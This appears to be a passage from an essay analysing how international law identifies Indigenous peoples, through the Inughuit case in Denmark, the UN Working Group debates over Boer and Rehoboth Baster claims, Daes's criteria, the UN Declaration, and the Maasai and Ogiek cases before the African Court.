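In November 2003 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument and upheld the award of 500,000 kroner. It held that it had to judge the group by its present circumstances. It found that, despite regional differences in language, business conditions and the legal system, the people of Thule lived under the same conditions as other Greenlanders in all essential respects. Neither the differences between Qaanaaq and West Greenlandic speech nor the tribe's perception of itself could change the result. The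 court concluded that the tribe did not retain its own institutions and was not a tribal people either. It found support in the ILO committee's report and in Denmark's declaration on ratifying the convention, made with the agreement of Greenland's government, that the kingdom had "only one indigenous people", the Inuit of Greenland.

The choice of date may have decided the question. The High Court found that the group had been a tribal people in 1953, while the Supreme Court considered its situation in 2003 and thought it unnecessary to decide what it had been in 1953. The convention's wording supports the later date, because a people must still "retain" its institutions, and the treaty had applied to Denmark only since 1997. But this approach lets a state benefit from the passage of time after it removes a community, and the Prime Minister's Office had admitted that the relocation was carried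 out unlawfully. It is uncertain how far the move itself made the Inughuit more like other Greenlanders. Most of the families went to the same village, and modern transport would probably have reached them in Uummannaq too.

The court's reasoning about institutions is less convincing. People who live under much the same conditions as their neighbours can still have a council or customary law of their own, and clause (b) requires only "some" institutions. The passages the European Court reproduces do not examine any particular institution. The Hunters' Council would have been an obvious candidate, though the Inughuit would have had to explain how a body Rasmussen set up had become theirs.

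In February 2003 Denmark and the United States signed a memorandum on taking Dundas, the area around the old village, out of the base. Such a change can trigger the right to return under Article 16, but the Supreme Court held that the Inughuit could not rely on this right because they were not a distinct people. The ILO committee had avoided this consequence. It thought that groups within a people can also make land claims, in which case the 1953 exiles could have asked to return as part of the Greenlandic people. The court had another ground for refusing, since it considered the expropriation legal and valid.

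A translation may have obscured the meaning of the ILO committee's remark. The remark ended by mentioning claims between different indigenous or tribal "groups", but according to *Hingitaq 53, Qajutaq Petersen, and Others v. Prime Minister's Office* (2004), a note on the case in the *American Journal of International Law*, the Danish version in the judgment has *folk*, or "peoples". Readers could therefore mistake a remark about groups within a people for one about disputes between separate peoples.

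The European Court of Human Rights declared the case inadmissible in 2006. It had no jurisdiction over the events of 1951 and May 1953, which came before the European Convention on Human Rights applied to Denmark, and it thought the Danish courts had struck a fair balance on compensation. It did not rule on whether the Inughuit were a people.

### Whether the Inughuit were wrongly excluded

The decisions rejected the Inughuit's claim to be a separate people, but did not deny that they are Indigenous, and the convention still covers them as Greenlandic Inuit. Under the convention, this exclusion was wrong only if the Inughuit still had their own institutions in 2003, or if 1953 was the right date for judging their status. The published reasoning does not show convincingly that they lacked such institutions in 2003, so the exclusion may well have been an error, but their self-identification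 cannot prove that it was.

UN human rights bodies have given that view more weight. *Concluding observations of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, Denmark* (2006) asked the state to pay particular attention to how Indigenous peoples identify themselves. The committee's 2010 *Concluding observations* on Denmark went further and recommended that self-identification be "primarily used" to determine whether a people is Indigenous. Calí Tzay (2023), writing as the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, took the same position in *Visit to Denmark and Greenland* and objected that the declaration of "only one" Indigenous people was contrary to collective self-identification. He cited Article 1(2) among his authorities, but that clause makes self-identification a fundamental criterion without ranking it above the definitions that precede it.

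Greenland's government also appealed to self-identification in its reply to Calí Tzay, who had described three main Inuit groups with three languages. It said that Greenland's Inuit are one people with three dialects and identify as such, and that he was disregarding this and the democratic process by which they had built a nation. The government had reason to defend that unity, because since 2009 Danish law has recognised the people of Greenland as a people with the right of self-determination, including the option of seeking independence. Despite its position that Greenland's Inuit are one people, the government had intervened before the Supreme Court on the side of the Inughuit in their case against Denmark.

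Self-identification cannot decide between the two claims, because both are claims of self-identification. A vote of all Greenlanders would let some 56,000 people outvote the Inughuit on whether the Inughuit are a people, while a vote among the Inughuit alone would assume that they are the group entitled to decide.

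## The UN Declaration and its missing definition

The Inughuit lost their case under a treaty that defines the peoples it covers. The UN's Working Group on Indigenous Populations, which drafted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, had no definition to apply, even to the groups that came to its meetings. Its members debated a definition at length in 1983 and 1984 without consensus, and Indigenous participants urged them to respect each people's right to define itself. After that, Daes wrote, the Working Group took a flexible view of who could attend and relied on Indigenous organisations to point out improper claims.

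A group's claim stood unless other Indigenous peoples objected to it. In her account, Daes mentions no standard of proof, judge or penalty for a false claim.

Admission brought little beyond a hearing. The United Nations' *Discrimination Against Indigenous Peoples* (1994), the report on the Working Group's July 1994 session, records about 790 attendees, including representatives of 164 Indigenous nations, organisations and communities. They could describe conditions on their land and comment on the draft declaration, but Daes asked them not to treat the meeting as a "chamber of complaints", since the Working Group had no power to deal with specific violations. A false claimant therefore took some speaking time from the others and perhaps damaged their credibility, whereas a people wrongly kept out might have had nowhere else at the UN to speak. A lenient rule was sensible, but it would have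 been much riskier if admission had come with rights to land.

States could object as well. A society representing the Pitcairn descendants attended the 1994 session, and on the last day Australia wrote to Daes that the descendants were not the Indigenous people of Norfolk Island. These islanders, who descend from the mutineers of the *Bounty* and their Tahitian companions, moved from Pitcairn to Norfolk Island in 1856.

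### Two delegations from southern Africa

The hardest cases for this arrangement came from South Africa and Namibia. Afrikaners, also called Boers, are white South Africans descended mainly from Dutch settlers. The Afrikaner Volksfront was a far-right group that wanted a separate Boer homeland. The Rehoboth Basters are an Afrikaans-speaking community in central Namibia, descended from both European settlers and the Khoi, the Indigenous herders of the Cape.

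In *On the Discrimination of the Rehoboth Basters*, written for the 1993 session, the Basters' lawyer argued that they were an Indigenous people because they had settled around Rehoboth in the early 1870s and made their own laws there before Germany imposed colonial rule in 1885 (Peeters, 1993). Germany recognised their rights and freedoms in a treaty that year. South African administrators suspended much of their self-government in the 1920s and later restored part of it.

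By Peeters's account, matters became far worse after Namibia became independent in 1990. The new government made English the only official language, switched Rehoboth's schools and offices from Afrikaans to English, took the assets of the community's authorities and transferred its communal land to the state. He put the community at 35,000 people and said that migrants from the north were swamping it. He asked the UN to express its concern to Namibia, which he accused of breaching every article of a UN declaration that was still a draft. The file is an advocate's brief and describes the government's reasons only as an "excuse" and a "pretext".

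Koch (1995), in *Rightwingers hijack indigenous indaba*, reported that the Volksfront had a larger plan, a rally in May 1995 to prepare resolutions for the next meeting in Geneva. The official convenor was the Basters' leader, J.G.A. Diergaardt, for the Africa Indigenous People's Council, but the telephone numbers for the council's secretariat led to the Volksfront's office in Pretoria. Invitations had gone to Bushman groups and Griqua chiefs, but also to the Zulu nationalist Inkatha Freedom Party and to Unita, the Angolan rebel movement. The International Work Group for Indigenous Affairs, which lobbies for Indigenous rights, saw the rally as a blatant attempt to hijack the UN process. Koch largely agreed, but added that many of the invited groups had real grievances.

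Other Indigenous participants had already objected in Geneva in 1994, when 82 of them signed a petition expressing concern about the presence of the Volksfront and the Basters because of their "alleged racist backgrounds". The signatories spoke for at most about half of the Indigenous bodies present, even if each came from a different delegation. The United Nations session report mentions the petition in its account of the general debate but records no decision on it. It lists both groups among those represented, alongside the Body Shop Foundation and Rock against Racism. Most of the Indigenous organisations appear in another list, but that list also includes "other organizations and groups", so the placement was not a ruling on any group's status.

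In the anthropologist Adam Kuper's more dramatic account, a self-styled delegation of Boers gatecrashed the Working Group's "inaugural meeting", demanded to take part on the grounds that the new African National Congress government threatened their culture, and were "unceremoniously ejected". But the Working Group first met in 1982, twelve years before that government took office, so this cannot have happened at its inaugural meeting.

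Kuper seems to mean 1995. An ejection that year is possible, but Daes supports only a milder version of events. In a note of June 1995, she mentioned that Indigenous representatives had challenged some people who described themselves as Indigenous. She wrote it a month before the 1995 session, so she was probably referring to the petition of 1994. She repeated the remark in her 1996 paper and praised this method of screening, but did not mention an ejection, which would have been her best example. The challenge is well documented, but the claim of an ejection depends on Kuper's account, and he gets the history of the Working Group wrong.

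### Whether the Boers or the Basters were Indigenous

The petitioners raised the same complaint against both delegations, but it has no bearing on whether either group was an Indigenous people. Bigotry may be a good reason to exclude someone from a meeting, but a people does not stop being Indigenous because its leaders are bigots. The two groups differ greatly in ancestry and history.

The best argument for counting the Boers as Indigenous comes from ILO Convention 169, whose clause on descent covers the descendants of people who lived in a country when it was conquered, when it was colonised or when its present boundaries were set. The Boers were already living in South Africa when Britain conquered their republics in 1902 and when the Union of South Africa was formed in 1910. Read literally, the clause would make the descendants of colonisers Indigenous if another empire later conquered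 them.

The ILO can hardly have intended to include the Boers. Martínez Cobo's definition excludes them because it requires continuity with a society older than the invasion, and their ancestors arrived with the colonisation of the Cape. *The situation of human rights and fundamental freedoms of indigenous people*, a United Nations Special Rapporteur's report on South Africa, identified the Khoi-San as an Indigenous people who had been dispossessed of their lands. Daes thought that Indigenous peoples differ from other peoples only because they had no chance to take part in building the modern state around them. Afrikaners did have that chance, and had led South Africa's government until two months before the 1994 session.

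The Boers' fear for their language and culture could still have been reasonable, but it was a matter for minority rights. Daes found that priority in time and attachment to a particular territory were the two factors never associated with minorities. A separate UN working group on minorities first met in 1995, and a group did not have to be Indigenous to raise its concerns there. The Volksfront would also have had to show that it spoke for Afrikaners in general, many of whom did not want a separate state.

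The Basters had a much better claim. They wrote their first constitution in 1868, on the way to Rehoboth, and revised it there in 1872, thirteen years before German rule. According to Peeters, they had taken over the office of chief and the annual tribal gathering from neighbouring Khoi communities. They were living in what is now Namibia when Germany colonised it, and they kept some of their own institutions afterwards, which is roughly what Convention 169 requires. Their claim is weakest on priority in time, because they came from the Cape and negotiated with the Nama and Herero governments already there, so others have an older connection to the region. Whether the Basters count as Indigenous depends on whether the word means being there before the colonial power or before everyone else.

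The Basters' connection with the Volksfront continued in another form in the Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization (UNPO), a body for groups without a state of their own. On UNPO's *Afrikaner* page, a politician from Freedom Front Plus, an Afrikaner party, names the Basters among the party's close allies in the organization. In UNPO's *Rehoboth Basters* (2008), a resolution that they introduced and the members adopted, the Basters say they have lost virtually everything they owned. The alliance may have damaged the Basters' reputation, but it is not evidence about who their ancestors were or what laws they made.

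So the Working Group's peer challenge exposed a weak claim but did not distinguish it from an arguable one. Indigenous delegates from southern Africa knew both groups and could have made the distinction, but nobody had asked them to say which criterion a challenged group failed.

Under the Basters' own law of 1872, a stranger who wanted to become a citizen had to wait six months while the speaker of their parliament notified the citizens, any of whom could object. If nobody objected, the stranger became a citizen. The Working Group also treated silence as acceptance, but it set no waiting period and did not notify the people most likely to know.

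### The argument over a definition

Bangladesh and India thought the Working Group should have a clear definition. Bangladesh's representative argued that self-identification could defeat its own purpose, because "true" Indigenous people would lose out if the UN confused their cause with those of other tribal and subnational groups. The argument has some force, since attention and money are limited. But both governments also had an interest in a definition narrow enough to exclude their critics. Critics at the 1994 session included women and students from the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where Bangladesh had fought an insurgency, and the Naga Peoples Movement for Human Rights, from north-east India.

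At the end of 1995, several states refused to negotiate the substance of the declaration until "Indigenous" was defined. Some argued that the term applied only where settlers from overseas had dispossessed the original inhabitants, which would have confined it largely to the Americas and Oceania. Daes replied that this drew an unjustified line between long-distance and short-distance aggression, and that no one could say how far an invader had to travel. Under the states' definition, the Osk of the earlier example would be an Indigenous people if their conquerors had come by ship, but not if the inland farmers had marched forty kilometres to the lake and treated them the same way.

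Governments in Africa and Asia had a better objection, that most of their citizens were native to the region too. Daes understood their unease and proposed asking whether a group is native to its own ancestral territory within the state, rather than to the whole region. The farmers may be as native to the country as the Osk, but they are not native to the lakeshore.

Most Indigenous delegates opposed a definition, saying the UN did not need one, and stressed self-identification. In 1994 one representative warned that a definition could include the wrong groups and exclude legitimate ones. Not all the delegates wanted to rely on self-identification alone. Mick Dodson, Australia's Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Social Justice Commissioner, wanted room for it but put an ancient connection with land "above all".

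Some Asian delegates disagreed, because their governments were already using the lack of a definition against them. Several representatives said that states were classifying their peoples as "national minorities" and denying them Indigenous rights. According to the United Nations report on the 1994 session, one Asian delegate proposed an explanatory note based on oppression and self-identification as well as decolonisation. By the following year, some Indigenous representatives from Asia were urgently calling for a formal definition. The government of Bangladesh also wanted one, but for the opposite reason. These delegates cared more about the wording than about whether the UN adopted a definition, because one that required settlement from overseas would have left them worse off than having none.

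Hatano asked how Indigenous organisations could speak of 300 million Indigenous people without a definition. A total does not require a single definition, because national estimates can be added together even if they use different criteria. A statistician could add the 900 names on the Osk council's roll to a neighbouring country's census count of people who speak a hill language. The sum would be good enough for a speech, but it would not show whether the sixty members of Dana's Lakeshore Nation should be counted. Hatano was right that anyone who cited the figure relied on judgements about who is Indigenous. Without a definition, those judgements were harder to see and criticise.

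### Daes's answer

In 1996 Daes concluded that no precise definition would work in the same way in every region. She had invited governments and Indigenous organisations to send their views on the question before writing, and received none. She proposed four factors that international bodies and legal experts had treated as relevant:

- priority in time in occupying and using a specific territory
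- voluntary perpetuation of cultural distinctiveness, for instance in language, religion, ways of making a living, laws or institutions
- self-identification, together with recognition by other groups or by state authorities as a distinct collectivity
- experience of subjugation, marginalisation, dispossession, exclusion or discrimination, whether or not it continues

The last factor includes past oppression, so a people can overcome discrimination without losing its status. This resolves her objection to Martínez Cobo's condition of non-dominance. The factor on self-identification also includes recognition by others, which gives outside views some weight. Either other groups or the state can supply that recognition, so a hostile government cannot block it alone.

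Daes said explicitly that the factors do not amount to a definition and may be present to different degrees in different places. This flexibility leaves difficult cases open. The Boers could claim distinctiveness and self-identification, and their defeat by Britain gave them some experience of subjugation. They clearly lack priority in time, but Daes did not say that any factor was necessary. The Basters could claim the same three factors with more justification, and their priority in time depends on whether one compares them with the Germans or the Herero. A sensible judge could use the list to reach the right result about the Boers, but the list would not prevent a careless judge from reaching the wrong one.

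As a remaining safeguard, she wanted the UN to entrust the declaration to a fair-minded body, open to Indigenous peoples and governments, that would let the concept develop in practice and differ between regions. Expert bodies would handle disputes over status through dialogue with both sides. Unlike peer challenge in Geneva, such a body could ask objectors for evidence, compare cases and give reasons.

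Daes blamed the failure of earlier definitions on politics. Some governments wanted to limit the concept to certain regions, and others wanted to separate "Indigenous" from "peoples" so that Indigenous groups could not claim self-determination. Politics probably explains much of the vagueness, but the Basters would be a borderline case even if no government had an interest in the outcome, because they arrived after the other groups in the area and before the colonisers.

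### From draft to Declaration

The Working Group agreed on its draft in 1993, and its parent body, the Sub-Commission, adopted it in August 1994. Article 8 gave Indigenous peoples a collective and individual right "to identify themselves as indigenous and to be recognized as such". This came closer to a right to recognition than anything in Convention 169. Because the right would have belonged only to Indigenous peoples, a state could still have denied that a particular claimant was Indigenous. But a state that accepted a group's history and culture would have struggled to justify refusing to recognize it as Indigenous.

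Governments then took over the text. In March 1995 the Commission on Human Rights set up a new working group to consider the draft (United Nations 1995). The group was still discussing self-determination in its tenth session, in late 2004, according to the United Nations' *Human rights and indigenous issues* (2005). In January 2004 the secretariat of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues noted that, after some thirty years of debate, no UN body had adopted a definition.

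The Human Rights Council, the Commission's successor, approved a revised text in June 2006, but African states delayed it in the General Assembly that November. Namibia, which the Basters had accused of taking their land, introduced the proposal. A committee of the Assembly accepted the proposal by 82 votes to 67, with 25 abstentions. The African states were concerned that the text did not define Indigenous peoples, and also about self-determination, control of natural resources and the unity of their countries.

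The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights responded in May 2007 with an advisory opinion. It said that recognising Indigenous peoples would not place some citizens above others and that, in Africa, the term did not mean first inhabitants. Barume credits the opinion with guiding African diplomats in the final negotiations. The negotiators added a preamble passage on differences between regions and countries and a provision protecting the territorial integrity of states, but they did not add a definition.

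The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 13 September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it. Bangladesh and Bhutan both abstained, though Barume calls Bangladesh the only Asian country to do so. The Declaration is not a treaty, and the Assembly did not create the body that Daes had proposed to decide disputes about who is covered.

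### What Articles 9 and 33 grant

The final text has no equivalent of the draft's right to identify as Indigenous and be recognised as such, but two of its articles deal with identity.

Article 9 gives Indigenous peoples and individuals the right to belong to an Indigenous community or nation, in accordance with its traditions and customs. This does not help Dana, because the Osk council applied its own custom and found no Osk great-grandmother. She would have a stronger case if the council had found the great-grandmother in its records and still refused Dana because of a quarrel with her father. She could then argue that the council had broken its own rules, although the Declaration provides no tribunal to hear her.

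The article can also protect a person from the state. Barume reports that the UN committee on discrimination against women invoked the same right to belong in a case against Canada, and called it essential to prevent forced assimilation. Customs can discriminate too, but Article 44 guarantees the Declaration's rights equally to Indigenous women and men. A band that itself expelled women for marrying outsiders could not easily defend the practice on the basis of custom alone.

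Under Article 33, Indigenous peoples may "determine their own identity or membership in accordance with their customs and traditions". They may also structure their institutions and choose who sits in them. If the Basters are an Indigenous people, the article protects their 1872 law on admitting strangers. It protects the Osk council's decision about Dana for the same reason.

Barume cites Article 33 to support collective self-identification, and the article's use of the word "identity" gives him some basis. But the article gives this power only to Indigenous peoples, so the Lakeshore Nation cannot use it to prove that it is an Indigenous people. The article also would not have settled the dispute in Greenland, where both sides could have invoked it.

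The American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the Organization of American States adopted in 2016, goes further. A 1995 draft defined Indigenous peoples as descendants of the first inhabitants and offered cultural distinctiveness as an alternative test. The final version leaves out both tests and makes self-identification a fundamental criterion, a phrase borrowed from Convention 169. It also requires states to respect a person's or a group's self-identification "in keeping with the practices and institutions of each Indigenous People".

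The qualification is useful for individuals because it lets the people concerned check a claim like Dana's, but it is hard to interpret when applied to groups. If a claimant group is judged by its own practices, it will nearly always pass. If it is judged by the practices of other Indigenous peoples, the clause does not specify which ones. Convention 169 avoids this difficulty by setting out objective definitions alongside self-identification.

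### Barume's test of historical injustice

James Anaya, an earlier Special Rapporteur, thought the UN Declaration makes clear who Indigenous peoples are by describing the violations they share. Barume based his 2025 report on this idea, making historical injustice the main objective test alongside self-identification. He also refers states to Convention 169's criteria of descent and surviving institutions, and his recommendations add cultural distinctiveness.

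This test excludes the Boers more clearly than Daes's factors do. The injustice Barume describes is racial discrimination against peoples whom others considered too backward to govern themselves or own their land. Britain gravely wronged the Boers, burning their farms and interning families in camps where thousands died. But it granted them self-government within a few years of their defeat, while leaving most Black South Africans without the vote. The Basters can point to colonial administrators who suspended their courts and elected council. They would not have to prove they arrived first, since Barume rejects first settlement as the sole meaning of "Indigenous".

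A test based on injustice also helps peoples whose continuity was broken, because the policies that destroyed the evidence of continuity that Martínez Cobo's test requires count in their favour. Barume asks states to include those who have lost their land, language or institutions, and Indigenous people who live in cities.

The test is less suitable for a people that has escaped harm. Suppose that no one has ever taken Osk land or interfered with the council. Martínez Cobo's definition could cover the Osk, but a strict reading of Barume's would exclude them because they have no injustice to redress. They should not have to wait for recognition until a mining company has drained the lake. When Barume discusses Asia, he mentions threats to ancestral lands as well as their loss, and states should apply that broader reading everywhere.

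Barume's rule that states may identify Indigenous peoples but not define them makes sense if the criteria come from outside the state, much as a judge can decide who is a refugee without having written the definition. Convention 169 supplies usable criteria for descent and institutions, though most states have not ratified it. But no comparable text specifies which injustices count or how severe they must be, so a state applying this part of Barume's test will have to write some of the criteria itself.

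Barume also worries about groups that share in Indigenous rights without claiming to be Indigenous. Environmental agreements and organisations increasingly treat "Indigenous Peoples and local communities" as one category. Cameroon's national human rights institution told him about a community forest scheme that covered both groups but did not benefit the Indigenous peoples, because local communities dominated its management. This is an example of the harm Bangladesh had warned of, but Barume wants to address it by keeping the two categories separate in law, without narrowing the definition of Indigenous peoples.

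In Geneva the objectors could speak, but no one was responsible for making a decision. Under Barume's procedure for "pretenders", who identify as Indigenous without having suffered the same or similar injustices, state institutions decide, with Indigenous organisations taking part. The procedure's fairness depends on those institutions, and a government that wants no Indigenous peoples on its territory can call every claimant a pretender.

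Independent courts offer some protection against this. In 2023 the Osaka High Court identified the Ryukyuans, from Japan's south-western islands, as an Indigenous people in a case about the return of their ancestors' remains. A 2019 Japanese law had recognised only the Ainu.

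## Maasai and Ogiek claims in East Africa

The Working Group first heard from an African community on 3 August 1989, when Moringe ole Parkipuny, a Maasai member of Tanzania's parliament, addressed it. This was five years before the Volksfront's delegates came to Geneva. The other African delegate came from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers who also live in Tanzania.

The Maasai are cattle herders whose territory spans the border between Tanzania and Kenya. In *The Human Rights Situation of Indigenous Peoples in Africa*, Parkipuny (1989) said that European colonial authorities had begun taking land from herders and hunter-gatherers at the start of the twentieth century, and that independent governments had continued. He said that these peoples had less access to schools and other services, and that other citizens regarded their ways of life as backward. He thought Indigenous peoples all over the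 world had the same problems. He did not claim that the Maasai had arrived before their neighbours. He asked for the right to keep a distinct culture within the existing states and denied wanting a separate one.

### A grievance older than the label

Parkipuny had been making similar complaints for years before he used the word "Indigenous" in Geneva. In *Being Maasai, Becoming Indigenous* (2011), the anthropologist Hodgson traces how he came to use it. She met him in 1986 while coordinating a church development team in northern Tanzania, and interviewed him about his career in 2005.

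In 1975 he wrote a master's thesis attacking a ten-year, $20 million American aid project meant to make Maasai herds more productive for the national economy. Two years later Tanzania's government hired him to work on the same project. The American aid agency objected, and as a compromise he went on a study tour of "proper ranches" in the United States. He found the tour monotonous. At an airport he met a Navajo man who invited him home, and he spent two weeks with the Navajo and two with the Hopi. The poor roads on the reservation reminded him of the cattle trails in Maasai country.

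He entered parliament in 1980 because he saw no other way to protest under one-party rule. He made speeches and filed one court case after another over illegal land seizures, but his colleagues avoided him and nothing changed. On a tour of Europe and Canada in 1983, he gave an interview to the International Work Group for Indigenous Affairs (IWGIA), the lobbying group that later condemned the Volksfront's rally. "Wildlife Have More Rights than Maasai", as the interview was titled, described how conservation rules in Ngorongoro threatened the herders' land. IWGIA commissioned a report on Ngorongoro and later sponsored his trip to Geneva. Jens Dahl, who sat on its board, thought that a member of parliament was less likely than other Africans to be arrested on his return.

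Parkipuny's choice of words in 1989 was strategic. He had tried parliament and the courts without success, and the Indigenous movement offered him another audience. But the thesis and the 1983 interview date from before any African community had taken part in the Working Group, so he cannot have invented the grievance to suit the forum. Neither source proves that the Maasai are an Indigenous people. That depends on other facts, which few people dispute, such as their language, their own institutions and their presence in the area before German rule.

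### What the word brought and what it cost

IWGIA gave African activists money, training and introductions. In 1993 it supported a conference in Denmark that focused on East African herders, the Bushmen, the Pygmies and the Tuareg. It paid for activists to attend UN meetings and funded some African organisations' work on land rights. In 1999 it co-sponsored a conference in Tanzania, which was followed by a three-week course on Indigenous rights with funding from the European Union and the Saami Council. Many of the activists Hodgson interviewed said they learned about the movement through the Tanzania conference and the course.

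So outsiders helped to decide which Africans would think of themselves as Indigenous, and groups that nobody invited had less chance to make a claim. This is a good reason to look for peoples the movement overlooked, but it gives little reason to doubt the ones it found. They could already have been Indigenous before anyone told them about the category, just as a tenant is already a tenant before learning from a lawyer that the law protects tenants.

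The money had worse effects inside the Maasai organisations. *Review of Being Maasai, Becoming Indigenous* (Irlbacher-Fox, 2012) summarises Hodgson's finding that the organisations spent programme funds on cars and drivers, while their leaders built big houses, travelled constantly and feuded over funding and legitimacy. Donors largely set the agenda and paid a class of professional Maasai to represent the oppressed herder in a way the donors liked. Many villagers could not guess what the organisations were for.

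According to Fratkin (2012), who also reviewed the book, Hodgson took part in many of the activists' discussions and held focus groups, particularly with women and with Maasai outside the elite. Her closeness to the leaders could have biased her in their favour, so her unflattering findings are more credible. Focus groups can show that some villagers knew nothing about the organisations, but not what share of the Maasai knew nothing about them.

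The villagers' ignorance casts doubt on whether this was collective self-identification, since a few educated activists spoke for many people who had probably never discussed the claim. Donors and UN officials had good reason to ask whom the activists represented. But activists who are not accountable to their people can still describe them correctly, and the land losses they described had occurred whether or not the villagers had authorized them to speak.

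In Tanzania, the label "Indigenous" antagonised the government, which alone could stop the land seizures. Hodgson found that international recognition did not lead to recognition in Tanzania, and that most of the activists eventually stopped using the word. Instead, they spoke of securing "pastoralist livelihoods" and approached the government as citizens and voters. This improved their working relationship with the government and won limited concessions, but the focus on pastoralism excluded the Hadza, who keep no livestock.

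The change of vocabulary shows that the Maasai chose the word "Indigenous" for its usefulness, but it doesn't prove, as critics could claim, that they never meant what they said in Geneva. People also drop true claims when pressing them does them more harm than good. If a people had to keep identifying itself as Indigenous to remain so, a hostile government could end its status by making the word too risky to use. Self-identification should therefore not lapse merely because activists have stopped using the word.

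### "We are all indigenous in Africa"

People in Tanzania told Hodgson "we are all indigenous in Africa" every time she presented her research there. Most African governments made the same objection. They added that Indigenous rights encouraged "tribalism", and they resisted any talk of collective rights or restitution.

In the everyday sense of "indigenous", they were right. African peoples had migrated, conquered and absorbed one another for centuries before colonial rule. The Maasai had themselves taken grazing land from others as they moved south, so they might well fail a test of first arrival. The fear of ethnic conflict also had a basis, since Parkipuny acknowledged in his speech that tribalism had already killed many people in several countries. But the objection does not answer his complaint, because herders who lose their pasture to a state farm are just as badly off when the officials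 who took it are African.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights replied in an expert report that it adopted in 2003 and later published with IWGIA. The experts accepted that all Africans are indigenous in relation to the Europeans who colonised them, but proposed using the term to describe the position of certain peoples within African states today. These peoples identify themselves as Indigenous. Their culture and way of life differ considerably from those of the dominant society and depend on access to their traditional land. They suffer discrimination or dispossession because others regard that way of life as less advanced. Who arrived first is not decisive. The experts had in mind mainly herders and hunter-gatherers, including the Maasai, the Hadza and the Ogiek of Kenya.

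This is a good answer to the governments. A civil servant in Dar es Salaam may be as native to Tanzania as any herder, but the state does not treat his way of making a living as an obstacle to progress. This answer also explains why the Maasai can qualify as Indigenous despite their migrations.

The disadvantage is that a people's status then depends on an endangered way of life. If the Osk gave up fishing and ran hotels, they would still have their council and their history, but the state could say they now lived like everyone else and were no longer Indigenous. Kenya used much the same argument against the Ogiek.

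### The Ogiek before the African Court

The Ogiek are traditionally hunter-gatherers and beekeepers in the Mau Forest in western Kenya. In *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority*, Claridge (2026) uses the 2019 census to put their number at about 52,000, whereas the judges used a figure of about 20,000. She was the Ogiek's lead counsel for much of the case and tells its history from their side.

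By her account, successive governments evicted the Ogiek without consultation or compensation, gave forest land to political allies and others, and allowed commercial logging and tea plantations. The Ogiek protested for about sixty years to officials, task forces and Kenyan courts. In October 2009 the government gave them and other settlers notice to leave the forest. Claridge, citing the notice itself, corrects the period given in the judgment from 30 days to 14. With help from three non-governmental organisations, the Ogiek complained to the African Commission, which asked Kenya to suspend the notice. In 2012 the Commission took the case to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose judgments bind Kenya.

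Kenya first argued the Ogiek were a mixture of ethnic communities and not a distinct group. At the hearing, its lawyers admitted that the Ogiek were an Indigenous population but said they had changed since the 1930s, adapted to modern life and now lived like other Kenyans.

The judges who heard *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* came from other countries, and the African Court's vice-president, a Kenyan, did not sit in the case. The African Charter, the treaty that the court applies, does not define Indigenous peoples, so in its judgment of 26 May 2017 the court drew on the African Commission's experts and adopted the four factors that Daes had proposed in 1996.

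On priority in time, the African Court relied on reports and both sides' submissions, which showed that the Ogiek had lived in the Mau Forest before others and had depended on it for centuries. This evidence was strong because Kenya had not disputed the Ogiek's ancestral ownership at that stage of the case.

The court found evidence of the Ogiek's cultural distinctiveness in their clans, social norms, ways of living from the forest, and language, though few people still spoke it. It reasoned that adapting to modern life had not ended their distinctness, because clothing and symbols could change while the values behind a people's view of itself often stayed the same. This is sensible, since otherwise a state could assimilate a people by force and then use their assimilation to deny their claim. But judges can't easily observe values, and a false claimant could profess them too.

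The court had better evidence on self-identification and recognition by others. The Maasai, Kipsigis and Nandi, who live near the Ogiek, regard them as a separate group. Their recognition carries more weight than the Ogiek's own statement because they had dealt with the Ogiek for generations, and some of them might have wanted the same land, which would have given them a reason to dispute the claim.

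As evidence of subjugation, the court cited the eviction and forced assimilation of the Ogiek and Kenya's failure to recognise them. The evictions were enough, and the court should not have counted the lack of recognition. If a state's refusal to recognise a group were evidence that the group is Indigenous, every rejected claimant would have some evidence, including Dana's Lakeshore Nation.

The court's use of priority in time does not fit well with the Commission's view that first arrival is not decisive. This did not affect the Ogiek, who satisfied both approaches. The Maasai would easily satisfy the Commission's concept, but they could have trouble with the court's first factor, priority in time, in places where they displaced earlier inhabitants. The court did not say whether a group must satisfy all four factors.

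The court found that the Ogiek were an Indigenous population and held that Kenya had violated their rights to property, religion, culture, natural resources, development and freedom from discrimination. Kenya had also argued that the evictions protected the forest. Claridge and Kobei report in *Protected areas, Indigenous rights and land restitution* that the court did not accept conservation as a reason to deny the Ogiek's status or the rights that go with it, and did not hold them responsible for the forest's depletion.

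### Recognition without land

In its second judgment, of 23 June 2022, the court ordered Kenya to pay 157.85 million Kenyan shillings, about 1.2 million US dollars, into a community fund, and to give the Ogiek collective title to their ancestral land within two years. Where companies or others held leases on that land, Kenya had to seek an agreement between them and the Ogiek. If they could not agree, Kenya had to return the land to the Ogiek and compensate the leaseholders. The court also required Kenya to fully recognize the Ogiek as an Indigenous people, including their language and religious practices.

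In October and November 2023, according to Claridge, armed forest and wildlife guards evicted more than 700 Ogiek from part of the forest, burning houses and schools. The Ogiek went to a Kenyan land court, which dismissed their claim in May 2024 because the area was legally a public forest. In March 2024, Kenya's National Land Commission had recommended that the state find other land for Ogiek who had not benefited from a resettlement scheme, and consider permits for beekeeping, medicinal plants and worship in the Mau. The Ogiek objected that this was not what the African Court had ordered. Ten Ogiek communities had meanwhile prepared for restitution by agreeing on their boundaries, registering their members and forming committees to manage the land.

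At a hearing in June 2025, Kenya argued that it had recognised the Ogiek by counting them separately in the 2019 census. It also told the judges that the Ogiek were not a "unique community", because they had different representatives and views. Kenya's other ethnic communities would all fail that test, as would almost any people, because they too have different representatives and views.

On 4 December 2025 the African Court issued its first ruling on whether a state had complied with its judgments. Kenya had paid nothing, had not finished identifying and titling the land, and had not published the judgments. The court held that acknowledging the Ogiek as an Indigenous people was not enough without practical steps that let them exercise their rights. It gave Kenya six months to report on its progress but declined to order new emergency measures against evictions, reasoning that compliance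 with its existing orders would be enough. Kenya had not yet submitted the report when Claridge wrote.

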